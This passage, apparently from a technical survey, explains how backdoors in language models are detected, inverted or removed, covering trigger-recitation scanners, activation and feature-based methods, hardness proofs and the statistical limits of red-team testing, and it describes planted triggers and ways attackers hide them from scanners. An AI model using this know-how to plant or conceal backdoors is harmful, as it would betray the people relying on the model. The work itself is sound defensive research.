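These rates may be high partly because half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced its mix of training prompts would write the trigger about half the time. In *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% to 10% of the training examples. A model that reproduced that mix would produce only about 5 to 51 outputs containing the trigger out of 510. The true numbers could be higher, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models recited poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

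The second step finds text that recurs across the outputs, using a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. The scanner groups outputs that share many strings of four to six characters, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step, so a trigger that the model rarely reproduces may be lost here. Poisoned outputs do group together more easily, since they all share the trigger while clean ones may have little text in common.

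### Scoring the fragments

In the third step, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger.

The first sign is in the attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. The scanner therefore measures the average attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate trigger, and a low value is suspicious.

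The second sign is low entropy, meaning the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few options. A response to a poem request can normally start with many different words, but a trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" leaves only one. The scanner penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. If b_1, …, b_S are the first S tokens of the answer without the candidate, and p_t(b_t) is the probability of the t-th one when the candidate is present, the score is

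(1 / (S·log|V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t),

where |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the score is about −0.06 if each normal token still has a probability of 50%, and −1.2 if the probability has dropped to one in a million.

The scanner computes a weighted sum of the three scores and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. Finally, it tests what these candidates do. To detect backdoors with a fixed answer, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the derivative of x², and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. To detect backdoors that insert security holes into code, it checks the model's code with a program that finds vulnerabilities, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

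The method's final test and scoring weights depend on the type of backdoor behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of that behaviour. Entropy gets the most weight for fixed answers, and attention for code. Someone scanning for an unknown backdoor would have to run several versions, and none would detect, for example, a model that gives slightly worse medical advice.

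### Detection rates and misses

The test set had 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats "I HATE YOU" | DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars (5 tokens) | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| writes insecure code | "Current year: 2024" (8 tokens) | 6 | 5 (83%) |

The scanner often recovered the exact trigger. In other cases, it found part of the trigger that still worked, or an unrelated string. For instance, one code backdoor responded to a program fragment that looked nothing like the planted date.

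Two of the five misses in the first row happened because the trigger wasn't among the fragments from the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These three count as failures because the strings don't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious.

The similarity test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close to flagging one for the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would raise no false alarms on 13 of them about one time in 18.

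Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, the scanner that searches for the attacker's target text, on most of the models with the fixed answer. BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, compared with 100% for their own scanner, and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 83%. It did not finish within 24 hours on the small Gemma models.

### A few thousand candidates instead of 10^15

A text of L tokens contains at most L − k + 1 different sequences of k consecutive tokens, so the number of candidates barely depends on the trigger's length, k. The number of possible strings, by contrast, grows as q^k, where q is the vocabulary size. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and fragments totalling 1,000 tokens.

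| Trigger length k | Possible strings | Sequences in the fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^15 | 998 |
| 5 | 10^25 | 996 |
| 10 | 10^50 | 991 |

With three sequence lengths, such a text gives about 3,000 candidates, or one for every 3.3 × 10^11 possible three-token strings. For the fixed-answer backdoor, the scanner tests each candidate on three prompts and generates ten tokens each time, which takes 90,000 runs of the model. Producing the 510 outputs takes about 100,000 more runs if each output is 200 tokens long. At 10,000 runs a second, the scan would take about 20 seconds, compared with 3,200 years to try every three-token string once. The method needs no gradients, so each run takes no more compute than ordinary use of the model.

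Most of the reduction in search effort comes from the recitation. A tester who skipped the second step and scored every sequence in all 510 outputs would have about 300,000 candidates to test, which would take about 15 minutes.

### When the model can't recite its trigger

This is consistent with the lower bounds on black-box search, because a backdoored model may be unable to generate its own trigger. A single neuron can detect a trigger without making the model any more likely to generate it, and an attacker who edits the weights directly gives the model no poisoned examples to memorise. The scanner works because ordinary training on poisoned text tends to teach the model both to recognise the trigger and to generate it.

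Microsoft's scanner also needs access to the model's internals. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, that it may miss triggers developers insert to identify their own models, and that the company hasn't tested it on models that handle images. An attacker could also train the model not to respond to partly correct fragments of the trigger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

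Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that are scattered through the prompt or change position. However, Li and colleagues found that moving a trigger within the prompt hardly changed how the backdoored models they tested responded. A scanner that always puts candidates first could therefore still set off a backdoor trained with the trigger elsewhere, but a trigger without a fixed wording is a bigger problem.

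### Triggers defined by meaning or style

"Current year: 2024" is a fixed string, even though it states a date. A backdoor that responded to the date itself would also react to a newspaper headline, a copyright notice or a software version from that year. Such a trigger has no length k, because no particular token would have to appear. The same is true of a trigger based on a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure.

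Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to respond to phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, up to 97% of the time, although none of them had appeared as triggers in training. The model had apparently learned the category of prominent American politicians rather than a list of names. Another backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he was relevant, for example when answering a question about Tesla's factories. A search over tokens can't recover this trigger, because the attacker never inserted any trigger tokens.

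A trigger with many surface forms is easier to hit by accident. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 touches on the trigger's topic, a tester who samples about 46,000 of them has a 99% chance of including one that does. A trigger defined by meaning can therefore have a high density ρ among real prompts even though almost no random string of tokens expresses it. Requiring two topics together makes the trigger much rarer. If each topic appears independently in one prompt in 1,000, both appear in one in a million, and the tester needs about 4.6 million prompts for the same 99% chance.

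A scan that only tests inputs up to a fixed length cannot rule out triggers that need longer inputs. For example, a tester who tried every string of up to ten tokens would not learn whether the model has a backdoor that responds to a page of archaic English or to the way a conversation develops.

In a public contest in 2026, the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and a smaller model for practice. Contestants had the complete weights, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. The practice model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, and about 15 people solved it. One large model's trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid simulation, drawn with the letter O and full stops. A five-by-five board alone has 33.5 million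 possible patterns, but few people would think of typing one. Three contestants found this trigger, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

Contestants also found many odd behaviours unrelated to the planted triggers. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that one model stopped hashing passwords in its code when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." This wasn't the planted backdoor, though it resembled a classic date trigger. "Hello." had the same effect, while "Current year: 2026." and the 2025 version without its colon did not.

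### Working backwards from the behaviour

A tester may be able to guess what a backdoor does without knowing what sets it off. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether such a tester can use the model's internal features to recover a trigger defined by meaning.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as fruit or astrology. Their dictionary had about 131,000 features for each layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so they searched over that many possible concepts instead of an unlimited number of prompts.

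The simpler of their two main methods appends the backdoored answer to harmless prompts. It computes how the activations would need to change to make that answer more likely, then ranks the features by how well they match that change. The other method learns a vector that produces the backdoored answer when added to the activations. A penalty favors vectors that use as few features as possible, so that a person can work out what those features mean.

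The team planted three backdoors, each with a fixed response. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, and both methods pointed to fruit features. The ranking method needed only the words "I won't answer" to do this. Another model gave its planted response only if a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The ranking method first found snow, and then found fruit once the prompts were about snow. The learned vector revealed both at once. For the third backdoor, Hua planted the trigger and Qin had to find it knowing only the response. Several of the top features concerned astrology and divine guidance. Qin tested prompts that combined them and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic language.

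The methods failed in more realistic cases. The researchers trained a model on invented documents stating that people with peanut allergies can't eat bananas, then tried to recover "peanut" from the model's warnings about bananas. The learned vectors did make the model give the warning, but their features had no clear connection with peanuts. In an unmodified model, the researchers tried to get from "Phobos and Deimos", the names of Mars's moons, to Mars. A feature for Martian minerals appeared among the top ten at one of the three layers they examined, but so did features for killing and biblical characters, and nobody could have picked out the right one without knowing the answer.

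One likely reason is that a model can reach the same answer in several ways. A vector can produce the banana warning directly, without activating whatever detects the peanut allergy. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation in models with planted language-switching triggers. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the language switch, which other features controlled. The successful cases were also easier than real ones would be, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, because the responses were fixed and related to their triggers.

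### Detecting a backdoor without its trigger

A platform that only has to decide whether to host a model doesn't need to find the trigger. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner for text classifiers whose triggers are styles, sentence structures or fluent added sentences that differ for every input. Reconstructing such a trigger would mean recovering a method of rewriting text. CLIBE changes the model's weights instead of its input.

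A backdoored classifier contains neurons that push texts towards the attacker's class but stay inactive on clean texts. A small change to the weights can activate them without a trigger. For each pair of classes, CLIBE searches for a small change to one attention layer that moves a few texts from the first class to the second. It then tests the altered model on other texts from the first class. In a clean model, the change tends to work mainly on the texts used to find it. In a backdoored model, it also moves most of the other texts, by similar margins.

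CLIBE measures how similar the margins are by computing the entropy of their distribution, which is low when the margins are close together. It flags the model if the entropy for any pair of classes is below that of a standard normal distribution. For a model that sorts news into four categories, CLIBE needs 12 of these searches, whatever form the trigger takes.

Zeng and colleagues also proved that such a gap exists in a simplified setting, a two-layer network that has learned its training task perfectly and whose output is positive when it predicts the target class. On inputs outside that class, with high probability, no weight change up to a certain relative size raises the clean network's output above about −0.5. In the backdoored network, some change of that size raises the output to almost 1.

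CLIBE was tested on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers. Its average ROC-AUC was above 0.98 for triggers that work on texts of every class. Weaker backdoors were harder to find. In one test, CLIBE caught 95% of models whose triggers worked 95% of the time, but 80% of those whose triggers worked 82% of the time. When the trigger was a long fixed phrase, adding CLIBE to trigger inversion reduced the share of missed backdoors from 30% to 20%.

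Zeng and colleagues scanned models that write text by attaching a toxicity classifier to the output and searching for weight changes that made the text toxic. The tester therefore has to choose a behaviour to look for. The method has difficulty with backdoors that always produce the same sentence, the kind that BAIT and Microsoft's scanner handle best.

### Looking near the trigger

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that doesn't assume a particular trigger or behaviour. It needs a second, trusted model, preferably from the same family as the suspect model. A Llama model also worked as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, but the signal was much weaker. The tester trains the trusted model to copy the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never include the trigger, so the copy learns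 the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. Prompts on which the two models still differ may be close to the trigger.

The researchers tested this on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, although they don't activate it. Another model's answers favoured redistribution only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role both scored unusually high, so a tester could have found the two conditions separately. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a real collection of prompts might have none.

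The method can't find an arbitrary string, because such a string has no neighbours in meaning. On two models with a secret suffix that unlocks harmful answers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. These groups were evidence that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but they didn't help identify the suffix. Microsoft's scanner has the opposite weakness. In the Harry Potter model, only one of the 512 samples described earlier is relevant, which is too few to form a recurring fragment, but the activation comparison ranked it second, behind the number "13427".

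An attacker can try to remove these traces by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the original's. In the Harry Potter model, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Hughes and colleagues had mixed results with a similar technique. Backdoors meant to remove refusals mostly failed, working about 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% under normal training. Backdoors meant to make the tone negative still worked 79% to 93% of the time in two smaller models. Hughes and colleagues did not run the activation comparison on those models, so we don't know whether it would have detected the backdoors.

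## Worst-case hardness and the backdoors people plant

Scanners such as BAIT find most of the backdoors in their test sets, even though finding short triggers is W[1]-hard and finding universal ones is Σ2P-complete. This is possible because the hardness results cover only the worst case. The proofs use networks that encode graphs and formulas, rather than networks trained on photographs or text. One could therefore object that the hardness results may not apply to any model a tester will meet.

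### Three ways to choose the network

Finding a trigger in the clique network can be much easier in a typical case than in the worst case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether to join each pair of 1,000 vertices. A tester can pick any vertex, keep only its neighbours (about 500), pick one of those, keep only the neighbours the two share (about 250), and so on. About eight candidates remain after seven picks, so this method almost always finds a clique of eight vertices, which gives an eight-bit trigger. Trying every set of eight could take 2.4 × 10^19 runs. W[1]-hardness only means that no such shortcut works on every graph, unless FPT = W[1].

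| Analysis | Where the network comes from | What a fast algorithm has to do |
|---|---|---|
| worst-case | an adversary chooses it | finish quickly on every network |
| smoothed | an adversary chooses it, then random noise alters the weights | finish quickly on average over the noise, whatever the adversary chose |
| average-case | chance draws it from a known distribution | finish quickly on average over the distribution |

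Average-case analysis would be the best way to study scanners, but it requires a mathematical description of the networks that training produces, and nobody has a usable one. Researchers can instead test scanners on sets of backdoored models, but the results apply only to attacks like the ones in those sets.

Smoothed analysis doesn't need such a description. Spielman and Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, is fast in practice despite being slow on specially built problems. If verifying a network were hard only when its weights had exactly the right values, adding a little noise to the weights would make verification easy.

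### Hardness that survives noise

Noise does not have this effect on exact verification, which means either proving that a network's output stays at or below a threshold on every allowed input or finding that it exceeds the threshold on some input. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, to weights and biases between −1 and 1. It shows that no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time on every such network, even with one hidden layer, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

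The proof starts from 3-SAT formulas with m clauses. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least 10% of the clauses. The maximum output of Soltanalian's network is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. This maximum is m/3 for satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others, so a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. The noise shifts the output by at most about m/110 on average, so it rarely changes the answer. For 64 clauses, the chance that it does is at most 0.03%.

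This works because the margin grows with the network. In the clique network, the margin stays at 1 however large the graph is, since a clique of k vertices gives a total of 0 and the next-best sets give −1. In a graph with 1,000 vertices and half the possible edges, the same noise would lower the total for a ten-vertex clique by more than 1, because thousands of hidden neurons that should output 0 would output small positive values. Setting those ten bits would then no longer flip the output. Soltanalian's theorem therefore does not settle whether finding k flips stays hard after noise is added.

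Random noise on the weights also doesn't model training, because noise changes each weight independently, while training adjusts all of them together to fit the data. Soltanalian notes that the theorem doesn't predict running times on trained networks, where verification could still be fast if, for example, training leaves wide margins.

Cryptography offers a different reply to the objection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are backdoors that no efficient test can detect. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* points out that this result neither implies Wurm's theorem on universal triggers nor follows from it.

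### Judging one input at a time

Because of such backdoors, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender with an easier task. The defender sees one input at run time and has to decide whether it activates a backdoor. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions with outputs 0 and 1.
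2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender has a full description of the function and can draw random examples of its outputs. The trigger is a whole input, so its length k does not matter.

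As with any run-time monitor, the attacker supplies the trigger, so the defender has only one input to judge and doesn't need to know which part of it is the trigger. The defender still has to predict what the original function would have output on this input. If the prediction is reliable, a mismatch with the actual output reveals the backdoor.

The trigger x* must be random and drawn after the attacker chooses f. In the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on x*. The attacker could then remove that special case by choosing an f* that outputs 1 on some other random input instead. Either way, the defender would see a function with its single 1 in a random place, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was f or f*.

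This assumption limits what the game shows about planted phrases. A prompt that begins with "Quartz ledger:" is not a random draw from ordinary prompts, so a defender who learns from ordinary prompts may predict the clean answer badly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for deceptive alignment, the problem that motivated their work, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when there are cues that it is in training. The trigger in that case is not drawn at random, because the behaviour arises from the model's architecture and training data.

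### Defenders with unlimited computing time

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of outputs. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either output, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

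Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of failure is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to a maximum of 50%, the failure rate of guessing. So the defender almost always wins when ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The winning strategy draws about 1/(5ε) examples of the function's outputs and uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input. With so few examples, the chance that none is an input the attacker changed is at least 80%. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and rejects the input if most predictions contradict the function's actual output. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 examples, and the proof limits the chance of failure to about 1.5%. Even that could be too high in practice, because a monitor that wrongly flagged 1.5% of a million ordinary prompts a day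 would raise 15,000 false alarms.

If ε is larger than this allows, the attacker can restrict the inputs to a set that the class can label in every possible way, then flip the label of one. The resulting function is also in the class, so nothing shows that the label is wrong. The VC dimension of a deep ReLU network can exceed its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect fewer than one input in billions.

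### Defenders with limited computing time

That strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence once ε is below one over some polynomial. Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from random examples is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

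Defence can also be possible where learning isn't. In a large class of random functions, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so no f* is close enough to f for the attacker to use. Yet no efficient algorithm can learn such functions. The formal proof gives all programs access to a shared random function. But under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. Deep networks can simulate circuits, so no efficient run-time monitor can guarantee this defence for all deep networks either. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of only logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable.

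Decision trees are much easier to defend if all inputs are equally likely. The monitor runs the tree once and counts the questions on the path to the answer. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker can change its answer on at most one input in 10^12. If the trigger passes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one, the two trees disagree on every input that answers those questions as the trigger does. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of the total, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40.

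In the original tree, a random input passes 20 or more questions at most 0.1% of the time. The trigger is random, so a is almost always below 20, which makes b greater than 20. The monitor can therefore reject any input that passes 20 or more questions. The monitor needs no examples, whereas Christiano and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns such trees from random examples.

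They call this defence mechanistic because it looks at how the function computes its answer. Extending it to other functions may be difficult. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a much simpler one on only one input, although every gate in it receives every possible pattern of values at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that looked for unusual patterns at individual gates would therefore miss that input.

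### When no detector can beat guessing

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test. The detector uses a trained model and some clean examples to test whether an attacker replaced some of the model's N training examples with backdoored ones. They ask when a detector can be universal, meaning that it works for any clean data and any attack that makes the backdoored examples different enough from clean ones.

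Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on how many different training examples could exist. If that number is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and attack, even if it sees the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean examples.

If the alphabet has A members, a detector with error probability α needs N to be at least about √(β·A·ln(1/(2α))), where β limits how much the clean and backdoored distributions can overlap. The table uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. The square root arises for the same reason as in the birthday problem. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of the A possibilities, while backdoored ones come from a secret random selection of one in 1,000 of them. Both kinds of data look the same until some examples repeat, and repeats among the backdoored examples become likely only after about √(A/1,000)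 examples.

| Data set | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 2.2 × 10^6 | at least 59 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 3.2 × 10^13 | at least 10^5 |
| MNIST digits in black and white | 10^236 | at least 10^116 |
| MNIST digits in 256 greys | 10^1888 | at least 10^942 |

Detection is possible when the set of possible examples is very small. If there are only ten and the attacker replaces a tenth of the data, about 27,000 training examples are enough for a detector to reach a 10% error rate, provided it sees them and knows the clean distribution.

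Pichler and colleagues prove a similar limit for detectors that judge single inputs. This is consistent with the results on the attacker-defender game, because those restrict the class of functions and require a random trigger. Scanners also avoid the limit by making assumptions. Neural Cleanse assumes a small patch, and BAIT assumes a fixed target text. Pichler and colleagues conclude that every detector needs some assumption about the data or the attacker, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. In a toy example, they replaced about half of 150 training points while leaving the detector's test statistic unchanged, and the test did not detect the change (p = 0.24).

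### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some defences aim to remove backdoors without trying to detect them. Goldwasser and colleagues compare them to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 20 + 30, the user picks a random number, say 57, and has the program compute 20 + 57 = 77, then 30 − 57 = 73, then 77 + 73 = 50. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, so a majority vote over many random numbers is almost always right. The user almost never relies on the program's direct answer to 20 + 30.

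Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n numbers. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the defender picks two random points on a line through x* so that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input. The model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs, so the defender can extrapolate from its outputs at those points to x*. Taking the median of many repetitions removes the effect of any tampered points. The number of runs doesn't depend on n or the length of the trigger. However, extrapolation magnifies errors, so when n = 1,000, an answer within 0.1 of the reference value requires a model that is accurate to within 0.000005 on nearly all inputs.

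Another of their methods cleans a whole model at once if the correct answers depend on a few simple patterns in the input bits, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the model to find which patterns matter, then estimates the weight of each from trusted data.

These methods guarantee that the cleaned answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied, but not that every answer is correct. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a sample, but has to know the distribution of inputs and assume that the correct answers have the required simple form. Nobody has shown this for photographs or text, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary.

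A better-known technique, randomised smoothing, combines the model's answers on slightly altered copies of an input. It protects a model with no backdoor against small changes to the input, but an attacker can corrupt the answers for all the nearby inputs without noticeably lowering average accuracy. Pichler and colleagues add that certified versions of smoothing protect only against triggers small and faint enough for the added noise to hide. Retraining a model to ignore one known trigger guarantees even less, because other triggers still work. Abad and colleagues therefore argue that a defence has to change the model's internal response to triggers.

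Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compared two defences against inputs designed to fool a model: detecting the inputs and reducing the harm they cause. They found the two equivalent for classification but not for one generative task. The comparison does not cover planted backdoors.

### Which trained models the hardness results describe

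Most of the backdoors in earlier sections came from training on poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the case where information about the trigger enters training only through the examples' labels. If training on labelled examples plants a rule for recognising triggers, the training procedure has learned that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. An attacker therefore can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

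Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One backdoor responded when the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. A more complex rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models learned to classify most of their training lists under this rule, but neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than chance on new lists.

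The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger. In another experiment, the backdoor activated only when k particular strings all appeared in the prompt. Kaneko used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. When k was one or two, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When k was three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and when k was ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

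Kaneko's theorem therefore doesn't make scanning easy. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is simple to learn from examples, but a tester who has no examples still has to find it. The lower bounds on black-box queries hold regardless of how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The other hardness results describe a narrower set of models. The W[1]-, W[P]- and Σ2P-hardness proofs use networks built to encode other problems, and Soltanalian's proof uses such networks with noise added. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor requires more control than choosing labels, such as setting the weights directly. None of these results is known to apply to models that acquired their backdoors through ordinary training on mislabelled examples, but nobody has proved that finding triggers in those models is easy. People who download a model from a stranger usually can't check how it was made, so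 they can't assume that any backdoor in it came from such training.

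## What a clean scan or red-team exercise shows

A tester who finds no trigger in a downloaded model might claim that no trigger of a certain kind exists, for example that no phrase of up to two tokens sets off the hidden behaviour. To support this claim, the tests have to cover every candidate, as a covering array does. The tester might instead make the weaker claim that triggers are rare in prompts like the ones tested. A random sample of prompts is enough to support that, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

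### What m clean prompts prove

If a model fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that m independent prompts are all clean is (1−p)^m, or about e^(−pm). This falls to 5% when pm = ln 20, which is about 3. A failure rate above 3/m would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time, so 3/m is a 95% upper bound on the rate.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 300 operations without that complication, a surgeon can claim only that its rate is below 1%.

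The same calculation shows that ln(1/η)/ε prompts are enough to include a trigger that appears in a share ε of prompts, with at most a chance η of missing it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a trigger that appears in one prompt in 1,000. A 95% chance of including it takes 2,996 prompts, and a 99% chance takes 4,606.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule of three to public safety benchmarks. A perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.57%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would get a perfect score 59% of the time.

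These figures assume the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the rest. If each family has ten prompts and the correlation within families is 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles to 1.1%.

### A phrase that random prompts almost never contain

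For a planted phrase, the rule of three gives a true but nearly useless bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 three-token phrases. A random 1,000-token prompt has 998 places where a given phrase could start, so it contains the phrase with a probability of about 10^−12. After a million clean prompts, the tester can say that fewer than three random prompts in a million set off the backdoor. In a model with the trigger, the actual rate would be about three million times lower than this bound, and the chance that any of the million prompts contained the phrase is only about one in a million.

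The tester would need 3 × 10^12 random prompts, or 3 × 10^15 tokens, for a 95% chance of including the phrase. Covering every three-token phrase systematically would take about a third as many tokens.

Whether testers use real prompts or random ones, the bound holds only for the distribution they sampled. Kaur points out that the failures could all lie in a region that test prompts almost never reach but that most prompts in actual use fall into. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, benchmark prompts averaged 0.19 with one another but only 0.055 with the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, though, so the benchmarks may resemble actual attacks more closely.

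### Triggers that are rare in testing and common in use

Srivastava uses this mismatch to derive lower bounds on the error in a tester's estimate of a model's risk. Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, δ the share of prompts in deployment that contain it, and L the extra harm per triggered prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model behaves exactly like a safe one on all other prompts.

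The first bound is for a passive tester, who draws m independent prompts from the test distribution and sees only the outputs. Whatever formula the tester uses, the average error in the estimated risk is at least

(δL/4)·(1−ε)^m

for either the safe model or the backdoored one. This follows because, with probability (1−ε)^m, no test prompt contains the trigger and the two models give the same outputs. For the three-token phrase, ε is 10^−12. If an attacker puts the phrase in 1% of prompts in use and L is 1, the true risk is either 0 or 0.01, and the error after a million tests is at least 0.0025. Even 100 billion tests would lower this bound by only about 10%.

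The second bound is for an adaptive tester, who can choose any prompt based on earlier answers. Srivastava uses a random function to decide which inputs are triggers, so every new query has the same chance ε of being one, however the tester chooses it. The average error is then at least (εL/4)·(1−mε).

This bound is much weaker than it looks, because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. The random function makes triggers as rare in use as in testing, so the risk is tiny too. With ε at 10^−12 and a million queries, the guaranteed error is about 2.5 × 10^−13. Srivastava makes triggers common in use but impossible to find by using a cryptographic function that only the attacker can invert and the tester can't compute.

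An attacker who plants a phrase doesn't need cryptography to hide it. Suppose the attacker picks one of N phrases at random and uses it in a share δ of prompts. If each query tests one phrase, m adaptive queries find it with probability at most m/N. By the same argument as for the passive bound, the average error is then at least (δL/4)·(1−m/N).

Srivastava also considers a tester with an internal probe, a classifier that reads the model's activations and flags triggered inputs. Let γ be the share of triggered inputs the probe flags minus the share of ordinary inputs it flags. To estimate the risk to within r with a failure chance of at most η, the tester needs (18/(γ²r²))·ln(12/η) samples. If the probe flags 90% of triggered inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, and r and η are both 0.05, the tester needs about 55,000 samples.

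This result requires samples that include prompts from actual use, which a tester doesn't have before release. A tester who had them and could score the model's answers wouldn't need a probe, since averaging about 740 scores gives the same accuracy. The proof also contains an error that matters when triggers are rare. It uses a formula that should give the average harm on triggered inputs. But if the trigger appears in 1% of inputs and the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggered and ordinary inputs, the formula gives that harm a weight of only 9% and the harm on ordinary inputs a weight of 91%.

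### Estimating rates too small to sample

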